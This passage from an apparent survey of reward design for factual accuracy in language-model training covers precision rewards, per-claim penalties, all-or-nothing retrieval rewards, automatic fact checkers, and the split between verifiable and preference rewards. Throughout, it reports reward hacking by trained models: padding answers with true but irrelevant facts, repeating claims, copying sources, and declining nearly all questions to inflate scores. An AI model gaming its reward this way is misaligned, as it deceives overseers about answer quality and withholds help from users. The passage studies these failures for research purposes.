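Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. This is consistent with the model's precision of only about 56% when reinforcement learning began. Adding any claim more likely than that to be true would raise the expected average, so the policy could increase its reward by adding safe facts, even if nobody had asked for them. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well produced more of this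 padding, and GPT-4o rated the answers even lower.

The relevance term corrected the problem, and the researchers chose the version that rewarded precision and relevance, with λ set to zero, as their main model. Its precision was almost the same as the DPO model's (68.1% against 67.8%), so its main advantage was that GPT-4o preferred its answers more often.

However, a judge's preference can't replace the fact check. In the same paper, GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, in 68% of comparisons with the related Qwen 2.5 32B. Yet QwQ's precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims, 27.3 compared with 21.9, and GPT-4o may have detected these more readily than the errors. No people checked the answers of the paper's own model, so it is unknown whether readers would share GPT-4o's preferences.

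### A fixed cost for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, add up the scores of the claims instead of averaging them. The reward in their method, CURE, is F − 0.6T, where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Each supported claim therefore adds 0.4 and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6. The short Netflix answer gets 1.2 and the long one 3.6. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, however accurate the rest of the answer is.

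To prevent padding, an LLM judge also rates whether the answer is relevant, whether its claims can be checked, and whether they match the model's reasoning. If any of these ratings is too low, the whole answer gets a reward of −1, so a long list of true but irrelevant facts gets no credit for being accurate.

A policy can use the 60% rule only if it can estimate how likely its claims are to be true. Liu and Wang therefore first trained the model to list its claims with a confidence score for each, and then rewarded it for accuracy. When they tried to teach both at once, about 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct. In the final system, the model drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the answer. A developer can change this threshold without retraining the model.

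CURE's precision was 90.2% on LongFact, whose questions call for answers of several paragraphs, and 65.9% on biographies. Liu and Wang compare these scores with the 79.4% and 47.1% reported in the Meta paper by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and describe the difference on biographies as a 39.9% improvement. But the two papers seem to have measured precision differently. Both started with Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 60.0% on LongFact and 25.9% on biographies in the Meta paper, but 74.5% and 45.7% in Liu and Wang's. Relative to the starting scores in each paper, CURE gained 16 points on LongFact and 20 on biographies, while the Meta model gained 19 and 21. The starting scores may differ because CURE's model lists its own claims, while VeriScore extracts them from ordinary prose.

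Liu and Wang's tests of different per-claim penalties are more informative, because only the penalty and the confidence threshold changed. They plotted accuracy against recall, the share of a reference list of facts that an answer covers. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best overall range of combinations. With a penalty of 1, where a true claim earns nothing and a false one loses a full point, the model became cautious and covered fewer of the facts.

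### One error and the reward is zero

A stricter approach gives no credit for an answer that contains any error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. A language model reads the whole answer alongside passages from the web and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Because Binary RAR doesn't split the answer into claims, it processed answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

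The researchers argue that partial credit encourages reward hacking, since a change of style can raise a score without correcting any errors. With an all-or-nothing score, rewording an answer helps only if it removes the last contradiction or hides it from the checker.

This rule would seem to favour brevity even more strongly than precision does. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 3 claims is free of errors 86% of the time, and one with 24 claims 29% of the time. "I don't know" always gets the full reward. Two features of binary RAR counter this pressure. It fails an answer only when the passages contradict it, so it doesn't penalise claims that are absent from them, and it keeps the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

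The results suggest that these features helped. Binary RAR reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share fell by 43.0% with Binary RAR and by 29.1% with the VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward.

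The loss in quality was small partly because the researchers stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore model's score on AlpacaEval fell by more than that, so it isn't clear that the rule protected both models equally.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also used an all-or-nothing reward, but their models did give less detail. An answer scored 1 if reference documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, and an LLM judge then subtracted up to 0.2 if it lacked detail. A fully supported answer therefore scored between 0.8 and 1, while a detailed answer with one unsupported claim scored 0. If each claim had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 3 claims would average about 0.66 even with the full deduction, and one with 24 claims about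 0.29 with no deduction, so the deduction is too small to favor the longer answer.

We can use the reported precision and claim counts to calculate how training changed the number of true and false claims per answer. On 100 LongFact questions, the average answer from Qwen3-4B went from about 20 true claims and 2 false ones to about 14 true claims and fewer than 1 false one. It lost roughly three true claims for every error it avoided. On 100 biographies, where the original model knew much less, the average went from about 5 true and 12 false claims to about 6 true and 2 false. The average number of true claims did not fall there, even though the model had learned to decline about 30% of those questions.

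Wang, Yang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. A reward for beating the original model's answer on informativeness did not noticeably raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized errors in the original answers. A reward based on the ratio of the new answer's claim count to the original's raised the number of claims, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers. They concluded that the choice depends on the application.

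The two all-or-nothing rewards may have had different outcomes because they differ in how they treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Wang, Yang and colleagues penalised such claims and also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They report that a reward for ordinary precision did slightly better on claim accuracy than their all-or-nothing version, so strictness may matter less than these other choices.

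In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a VeriScore reward with Binary RAR in their own setup and found that average F1 scores differed by at most 0.7 points on each of four models. Both rewards made the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, slightly worse. It is therefore unclear how well such results reproduce.

### Claims of unequal importance

All these rewards give every claim the same weight, whether it states a founder's middle name or the dose of a drug. If an answer about a painkiller makes nine correct background claims and gets the dose wrong, its precision is 90%. Giving the dose ten times the weight of each other claim would lower this to 9/19, or 47%.

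*Baichuan-M3* weights its rubric criteria by importance, from −10 for serious faults to 10 for the most valuable qualities. A separate fact verifier splits the answer into claims, searches medical sources, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The fact score could also weight claims by importance. Doctors could set sensible weights for doses and warning signs, but it is harder to say in advance which details matter to someone reading about the history of a film company.

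Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral 7B to accept a precision target chosen by the user, such as 80% or 100%, along with the question. Instead of using a reward, they fine-tuned the model on about 3,300 examples. To make each example, Mistral wrote a biography and GPT-4 split it into facts. Mistral then estimated how likely each fact was to be true, and the researchers removed the least likely ones until the rest met the target. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph.

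The table gives the percentage of answers on 183 new biographies that met each target.

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target stated | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Target stated, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Target stated, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Training helped where merely asking for more accuracy did not, but the trained model still missed its target more than three times out of four. It met the 100% target more often than the 90% target, and any answer that meets the 100% target also meets the 90% one, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%. Average precision rose with the target, so the model had learned to adjust in the right direction. But users could not rely on it to reach the requested level, at least with a model this small.

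### How much detail an error is worth

Each of these rewards sets a level of certainty above which adding another claim raises the expected reward. The table gives that level for the short and long Netflix answers, ignoring the judge's preferences and any other penalties.

| Reward | Adding to 3 true claims out of 3 | Adding to 18 out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, F/T | never pays | above 75% |
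| F/(T + 1) | above 75% | above 72% |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.1 ln(1 + F) | above 67% | above 64% |
| Fixed cost of 0.6 per claim | above 60% | above 60% |
| F1 with K = 20 | above 13% | above 41% |
| All or nothing | never pays | makes no difference |

If K, the number of supported claims a full answer should have, is 20, F1 makes even a guess worth adding to the short answer. If K is 4, the short and long answers get the same score, and if K is lower, the short one scores higher. Supported claims beyond K also don't increase R. This may help explain how Luo and colleagues could train models to leave out reasoning they marked as unreliable, shorten the answers by 56% to 63%, and still raise F1 by about five points. Under the all-or-nothing reward, errors after the first don't lower the score any further.

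None of these levels is based on the subject of the question. Suppose a true claim is worth g to the reader and a false one does harm c. A claim is then worth including if its chance of being true is above c/(c + g). For travel tips, sending a visitor to a closed café might do about as much harm as sending them to a good one does good, which puts the level at 50%. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the level is 99%. The fixed penalty of 0.6 sets the level at 60%, which assumes that one false claim cancels one and a half true ones. That is too lenient for drug doses and stricter than necessary for travel tips.

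Even with better fact checking, developers would still have to decide how much useful information a model should give up to prevent harm. Evidence can show how often a wrong dose injures someone, or how much detail a model must give up to avoid one more error, but the decision is a matter of preference and depends on who is asking. A nurse who will look up the dose anyway may want the fuller answer, while a parent who will act on it immediately may not. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues accept this when they call two of their reward settings reasonable, depending on whether one wants more accurate or more detailed answers.

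So a correctness score already contains a preference, usually one that researchers chose because it did well on their tests. Developers could instead ask people for their preference by showing raters the short and long answers with the errors marked. The long answer has 15 more true claims and 6 more false ones, so choosing it implies that an error matters less to the rater than two and a half true claims. Someone planning a holiday might well choose it, but would probably reject it if the claims were about a child's dose of medicine.

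## How far automatic fact checking can be trusted as a reward

A reward for supported claims is only as reliable as the program that checks them. The first large comparison with people, by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, was encouraging. It compared their checker, SAFE, with crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts. VentureBeat reported that the two agreed on 72% of the facts, that SAFE was right in 76 of 100 disagreements the researchers examined, and that SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers. If those 100 were typical, SAFE was right about at most 93% of the facts and the crowdworkers about at most 79%, since both could be wrong when they agreed.

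The researchers called this superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, objected that SAFE had only beaten underpaid crowdworkers, not professional fact-checkers. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) add in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's developers validated it only on biographies, which are unusually easy to split into facts.

A fact checker that is right 93% of the time can still be a poor reward if a policy learns to write the kinds of sentences the checker misjudges. In October 2026, researchers tested how well fact-checking rewards work by rebuilding five published training methods.

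### Five methods on one model

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, first tried to reproduce the published results of five methods, each in its original setting. Two were FLAME and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The third, Huang and Chen's *FactAlign* (2024), trains on whole answers and single sentences that SAFE has marked as good or bad. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH (both 2026), train on short questions with known answers and sometimes reward the model for declining to answer.

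None of the results reproduced in full. FLAME made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training did, compared with 5.6 points in the original paper. But an LLM judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% originally. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a judge that was no longer available, so they can't tell why their results differed from the original.

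KnowRL's released model reproduced the paper's gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, the score counts only questions the model answers, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%. It answered two of the 500 questions correctly, down from nine before training.

Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results with VeriScore. The table shows the average number of claims per biography and the factual precision on 490 biographies and 248 general requests for information. In the "relevant" columns, claims that don't address the request get no credit.

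| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies | Biographies, relevant | General requests | General requests, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
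| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH's apparent lead on biographies is misleading because its biographies averaged about three words. Its low score on general requests is just as misleading, because most of its answers there contained no claims and scored zero. Excluding those answers raises its precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

The only other significant gain in long answers was on biographies, where FactGRPO's F1 score for relevant claims was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K, the number of supported claims expected in a full answer, from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's share of correct answers fell from 41.6% to 23.1%.

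These results are weak evidence of how the methods perform at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They also trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on one fairly small model. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number. In a test with the original setup, those steps raised biography precision by 1.1 points, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported a gain of 21.2. Amatya and colleagues accept that this tests the shortened training rather than the method itself. They also left out FAITH's final stage, which looks up evidence, because its data weren't available.

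They wrote to the researchers behind all five methods. Only FAITH's researchers had replied by the time of writing, supplying the missing data and confirming that a configuration file had been lost.

### Credit for true claims that nobody asked for

Like Chen, Kulikov and colleagues before them, Amatya and colleagues found answers padded with true but irrelevant facts. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version of the model trained without the relevance term wrote that it had no information about him. It then wrote that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for precision.

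The relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the reward. An answer about Suarez with 10 of its 20 claims supported would get at most 0.58, so the general remarks about gardening would still score higher.

The results barely changed when Amatya and colleagues retrained the model with the relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that the same term made GPT-4o choose the answers more often, but they trained for much longer.

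The study shows that the reward gives credit for filler, meaning claims that are true but irrelevant, but it doesn't show that 400 steps of training made the model write more of it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, compared with 36% to 46% across all the methods that gave long answers. Removing credit for these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests, and the untrained model lost about as much as the others.

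Repetition can also earn credit. VeriScore credited one FactAlign biography twice for describing its subject as a community leader, once for "a community leader" and once for "an community leader". *Core* (2024) had already warned that vague, trivially true or repeated claims can raise factual precision. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models can raise rewards for faithfulness to sources by copying from them.

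It is hard to filter out irrelevant claims without losing relevant ones. SAFE has a relevance check, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because it also removed claims worth checking. Two people reviewed a sample of the decisions made by Amatya and colleagues' filter. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper estimates.

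The rewards designed for short questions had other problems. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure. In four of the early training attempts, the model ended up declining nearly every question. The fact-checking part of the reward didn't work on requests for long answers, because it looks up Wikipedia articles by title and a question has no title. FAITH trained its model on short reference answers, which probably explains why the model wrote three-word biographies.

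Amatya and colleagues also used each method's reward to score the other methods' answers, leaving out FAITH's very short ones. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers higher than the others, but only because the others weren't in the format it required.

### When the evidence is missing

An automatic checker can only compare a claim with the pages it finds. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same biography claims against only the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and for the untrained model it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FactGRPO and FLAME also moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it.

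Huang and Chen found that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search made very little difference. Their counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. But they searched all of Wikipedia rather than one article. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a large drop in scores, because two checkers can rank answers alike even if one is much stricter.

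Most claims that fail these checks haven't been shown to be false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and left 135 unsettled. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", but the search results contradicted only about one in 16 of those claims.

Model answers can contain a higher share of false claims when the questions are about rumours. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Professional annotators found that evidence from approved websites contradicted 13% of the claims and was not enough to judge another 29%.

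If a reward treats unsettled claims as false, it penalises a true story about Netflix's first office that no website mentions as much as an invented one. This encourages the policy to keep to well-documented facts. Binary RAR avoids this by penalising only contradictions, but it doesn't penalise an invented story if no page contradicts it.

Two checkers can also disagree about the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports an audit of 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search in which one checker found 28.8% unsupported and another found 11.0%. Both found the highest rate in finance, so they were better at comparing subjects than at measuring how many claims were unsupported.

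### Rejections are less reliable than acceptances

Two of the researchers on the Amatya study checked VeriScore's accuracy by separately judging 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They relied on the search results rather than their own knowledge and, like VeriScore, counted a claim as unsupported if the results didn't settle it. The two researchers agreed on 203 claims. Judged against their shared verdicts, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

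These figures probably overstate VeriScore's accuracy, since they leave out the claims on which the two reviewers disagreed. Still, they suggest that VeriScore rarely accepts an unsupported claim but often rejects a supported one. On general requests, it accepted 61.8% of the untrained model's claims. If the audit's rates applied here, the evidence would support about 73% of the claims, and VeriScore would have rejected nearly a fifth of those.

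Such mistakes matter most when the checker is used as a gate, so that an answer passes only if every claim in it does. If the checker rejects 18% of supported claims at random, an answer with ten supported claims passes about 14% of the time.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested a newer, web-searching checker built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 against experts' verdicts on AI answers about the news. It too was better at confirming claims than at rejecting them. But senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the checker had rejected and the experts had marked as true, and found that 60% of the rejections were correct or involved a real ambiguity. In one example, an answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

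Some apparent errors may therefore reflect a stricter standard. The experts also often disagreed with each other, with agreement of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), both reviewers judged that 38% of a sample of supposed checker errors were debatable or were mistakes in the original labels.

Automatic checkers also tend to be less accurate on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues marked whether each claim directly answered the question or only added background. All six models they tested were less accurate on the direct answers, which made up only a quarter of the claims. For a question about when Netflix was founded, a checker may be more reliable on a remark about DVDs by post than on the founding date, and a reward that counts all claims equally would hide this difference.

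Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have learned VeriScore's quirks during training. They ran VeriScore with different language models in training and in the final test, which guards against the quirks of one language model but not against faults in VeriScore's procedure.

Having people review every rejection would be too expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have each claim checked from scratch. The untrained model's biographies contained about 16 rejected claims each, so reviewing the rejections in one biography would cost roughly $117. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored about 16,000 answers during training, and reviewing the rejections in that many biographies would cost about $1.9 million. At the same price per claim, an audit of 300 claims would cost about $2,250 and could show before training starts whether a checker tends to reject true claims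 or accept false ones.

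## Sending each prompt to a verifier or a preference model, 2024 onward

A program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known answer makes far fewer mistakes than a fact checker reading a biography, and it needs almost no compute. From late 2024, developers began to make such checks a regular stage of training. In practice, they separated correctness from preference by sorting prompts, rewarding correct answers where a program could check them and relying on preferences for the rest.

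### Which prompts got which reward

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. Ai2 trained Meta's Llama 3.1 first to imitate example answers, then on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally with RLVR. The RLVR prompts were school and competition maths problems and instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit, but did not include ordinary questions of fact.

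Checkable prompts were not all equally useful. According to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, the largest Tulu 3 model did better when the RLVR stage used only competition maths, while smaller models had benefited from a more varied mix.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards. The model earned one reward when its final answer matched the known one or its program passed the tests, and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning between set markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this model because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its rewards did not favour readable writing, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

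To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then trained R1 by reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards and a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

After more fine-tuning, which added writing and other general tasks, DeepSeek trained R1 in a final stage of reinforcement learning on both kinds of prompt. Maths, coding and logic problems kept their rule-based reward. For general prompts, either a helpfulness or a safety reward model scored the responses, depending on which dataset the prompt came from. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

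The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. It compared the two answers in each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. None of the prompts were reasoning problems. "When was Netflix founded?" would presumably count as a general prompt, so the penalty for a wrong date would depend on whether DeepSeek-V3 detected such errors and preferred answers without them. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, the final model, R1, got 30.1% right, about the same as R1-Zero's 30.3%. On AlpacaEval's test of general answer quality, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%.

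### More recent divisions

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later model, describes about 100,000 training prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs check whether answers follow instructions, while an LLM judge scores open-ended chat from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. The general chat prompts include political debates and college exam questions for which experts wrote objective answers, so a prompt's category doesn't reliably indicate whether it has a correct answer.

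DeepSeek still uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has dropped reward models that output a single number. Instead, the language model being trained judges each answer using a rubric, and it learns to answer and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring robust and requires few human ratings. But a model that has wrongly learned that Netflix was founded in 1995 may both write that date and approve it.

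DeepSeek-V4 also separates tasks by training different models. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialists, each with its own prompts and rewards, and then trains a single model to reproduce their outputs. This replaces a stage in which one model learned from several kinds of reward at once. DeepSeek still has to set priorities, which it does by weighting each specialist by importance.

Ai2 and DeepSeek publish unusually detailed accounts of their training, so their choices may not be typical of other developers.

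### How RewardAgent adds checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, give every answer a preference score and add the results of whichever checks suit the prompt. Their system, RewardAgent, computes

r = λ·r_RM + Σ wᵢ·aᵢ

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, each aᵢ is the score from one of the selected checkers, and λ and wᵢ are weights. The researchers used ArmoRM as the reward model and set every weight to 1.

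The router is a language model that reads the user's request and a short description of each of two checkers, then picks the ones that apply. The fact checker lists the facts on which two answers differ. It then writes search queries about those differences, gathers evidence from Google or from a language model's own knowledge, and scores each answer 0 or 1.

For the two Netflix answers, the fact checker would look up little besides the founding year, which takes far fewer searches than checking every claim, as FActScore does. But if both answers give the same wrong year, 1995, the checker won't look it up and will miss the error. Training on the pair will then make one of the two wrong answers more likely.

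The other checker handles constraints such as "use exactly three sentences". It extracts them from the request, writes Python code to test each one, and runs the code, rewriting it if it produces an error. An answer's score is the fraction of constraints it meets. The reward model still judges softer requirements, such as a warm tone.

Even when every weight is set to 1, the balance between the fact check and the reward model depends on the reward model's scale. If the reward model scores answer A 0.4 higher for its polished prose and B gets 1 point for the correct date, B wins by 0.6. If another reward model spread its scores more widely and put A ahead by 2, A would win by 1 despite failing the fact check.

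### What the checks added

Peng and colleagues tested whether RewardAgent could pick the better of two answers. They used pairs from RM-Bench and JudgeBench in which factual correctness matters. They also built IFBench, a test of 444 pairs in which only one answer meets every constraint in the request.

RM-Bench includes a set of hard pairs in which the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the correct one. ArmoRM alone picked the correct answer in only 34.6% of these pairs. With GPT-4o mini running the router and the checkers, RewardAgent raised this to 60.2%.

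To test whether the fact-checking procedure itself mattered, Peng and colleagues replaced it with a single step in which GPT-4o mini scored each answer. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench. Since GPT-4o mini still provided a second judgment, the loss on RM-Bench must come largely from removing the step-by-step comparison. The JudgeBench drop is harder to interpret because accuracy rose to 58.8% when they also replaced the constraint checker. Part of that drop may therefore come from how the remaining scores interacted.

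RewardAgent was less accurate on average when its fact checker searched Google (70.3% across the three tests) than when it relied on GPT-4o mini's stored knowledge (72.5%). Most of the difference came from JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.7% with search. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text. GPT-4o mini may also have been able to supply most of the facts without search, as GPT-4o probably could in the test by Findeis and colleagues.

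The researchers then used RewardAgent to label training data. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 requests, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each formed a preference pair for DPO. When ArmoRM alone scored the answers, training lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 54.8% to 51.6%. With RewardAgent's scores, accuracy was 55.3%. The checks seem to have prevented a loss rather than taught the model new facts. They did not make the answers less appealing, as the two versions scored similarly on MT-Bench (6.1 with RewardAgent and 6.0 with ArmoRM).

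### How much depends on the router

Peng and colleagues also replaced RewardAgent's router with an "oracle" that always used the fact checker on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and the constraint checker on IFBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly with each of two language models running the system. In the Llama version, a separate coding model ran the constraint checker.

| Language model | Who chooses the checker | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
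|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Router | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oracle | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Router | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Oracle | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, imperfect routing lowered scores by two to four points. With Llama 3 8B, it lowered them by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench, where RewardAgent scored barely above chance. With the oracle, however, the Llama version did slightly better than the GPT-4o mini version on both tests of facts. So the smaller model could check facts well enough for these tests but was poor at deciding when to do so. It may have left out the fact checker when it was needed, or included a constraint checker that only added noise.

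The oracle is also an easier case than real use, because each benchmark calls for just one kind of check.

### Prompts that need more than one kind of judgment

Suppose a user asks for an upbeat paragraph about when Netflix was founded and how much revenue it has cost cinemas. The first question has a correct answer. Well-informed people may disagree about the second, because the answer depends on an estimate of how many people would have gone to the cinema if Netflix hadn't existed. How upbeat the paragraph should be is a matter of taste.

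A system that gives each prompt a single type of reward can't handle the year, the estimate and the tone together. A verifier with a reference answer could check the year, but it would have to treat one estimate as correct, and it would ignore the tone. A preference model would take the tone into account but might give a high score to a response with the wrong year. FLAME's classifier has the same limitation because it labels whole prompts.

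RewardAgent can check facts and still take tone into account, but its fact checker gives each answer a single score of 0 or 1. If two answers agree on the year but differ on the lost revenue, the checker will pick out that difference and may fail one answer based on whichever estimate its search returns. If one answer has the right year and the other has the better-supported estimate, a single score can't record that each is better on one point.

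RewardAgent's router reads the request but not the answers, so it can also miss factual claims that the request didn't ask for, such as a wrong founding year in a toast to a Netflix employee. Findeis and colleagues avoided this problem by having their system assess each answer before choosing tools.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) scores each answer with a rubric, a rating of overall quality and code that checks constraints, then combines the three scores. The training data were about 13,000 prompts for writing, decision support and following explicit instructions. The full combination did best on IFEval, and adding the code checks improved on the other two scores alone. This is expected because IFEval tests the kind of constraint that code can check, so the result provides no evidence about factual accuracy. Other developers have sorted the individual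 criteria in a rubric instead of whole prompts.

### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Sorting prompts would matter less if training on maths also improved a model's other answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the prompts and the reward separately. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts included competition maths problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, and open-ended chat requests.

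The table gives the percentage of maths problems solved on MATH500 and the scores on two tests in which an LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
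| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths, half chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Rewarding correct maths answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so maths training carried over to chat. The base model had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so almost any training on answering requests might have produced some of this gain. General-Reasoner, which learned from a verifier on 46 times as many checkable prompts, scored only 30.3%, about half the score of the model trained on chat with a reward model.

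Training carried over more fully from chat to maths. The chat-trained model was trained without reference answers, yet it solved almost as many maths problems as the model trained with a maths verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from preferences. The verifier still helped on the hardest problems. On AIME, the model trained with it solved 14.3%, and the chat-trained model solved 11.7%.

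The last two rows compare splitting the prompts between a verifier and a reward model with using a single reward model for all of them. Using the verifier for the maths half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5 and barely changed Arena-Hard. The researchers had divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and another divisor might have given a different balance between the benchmarks.

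Yin and colleagues also tried using the two rewards one after the other, which doubled the amount of training. With the maths verifier first and the reward model second, the model solved 83.2% of MATH500 and scored 80.3% on Arena-Hard. The reverse order also worked, with 80.4% on MATH500 and 80.2% on Arena-Hard, but it may not work as well in large models, where longer training gives a policy more time to exploit the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers DeepSeek-R1, argues that preference rewards became feasible for R1 only after rule-based training had made its reasoning solid.

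The size of the advantage on chat depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained model on AlpacaEval fell from 31.3 points to 13.0, still well outside the margin of error.

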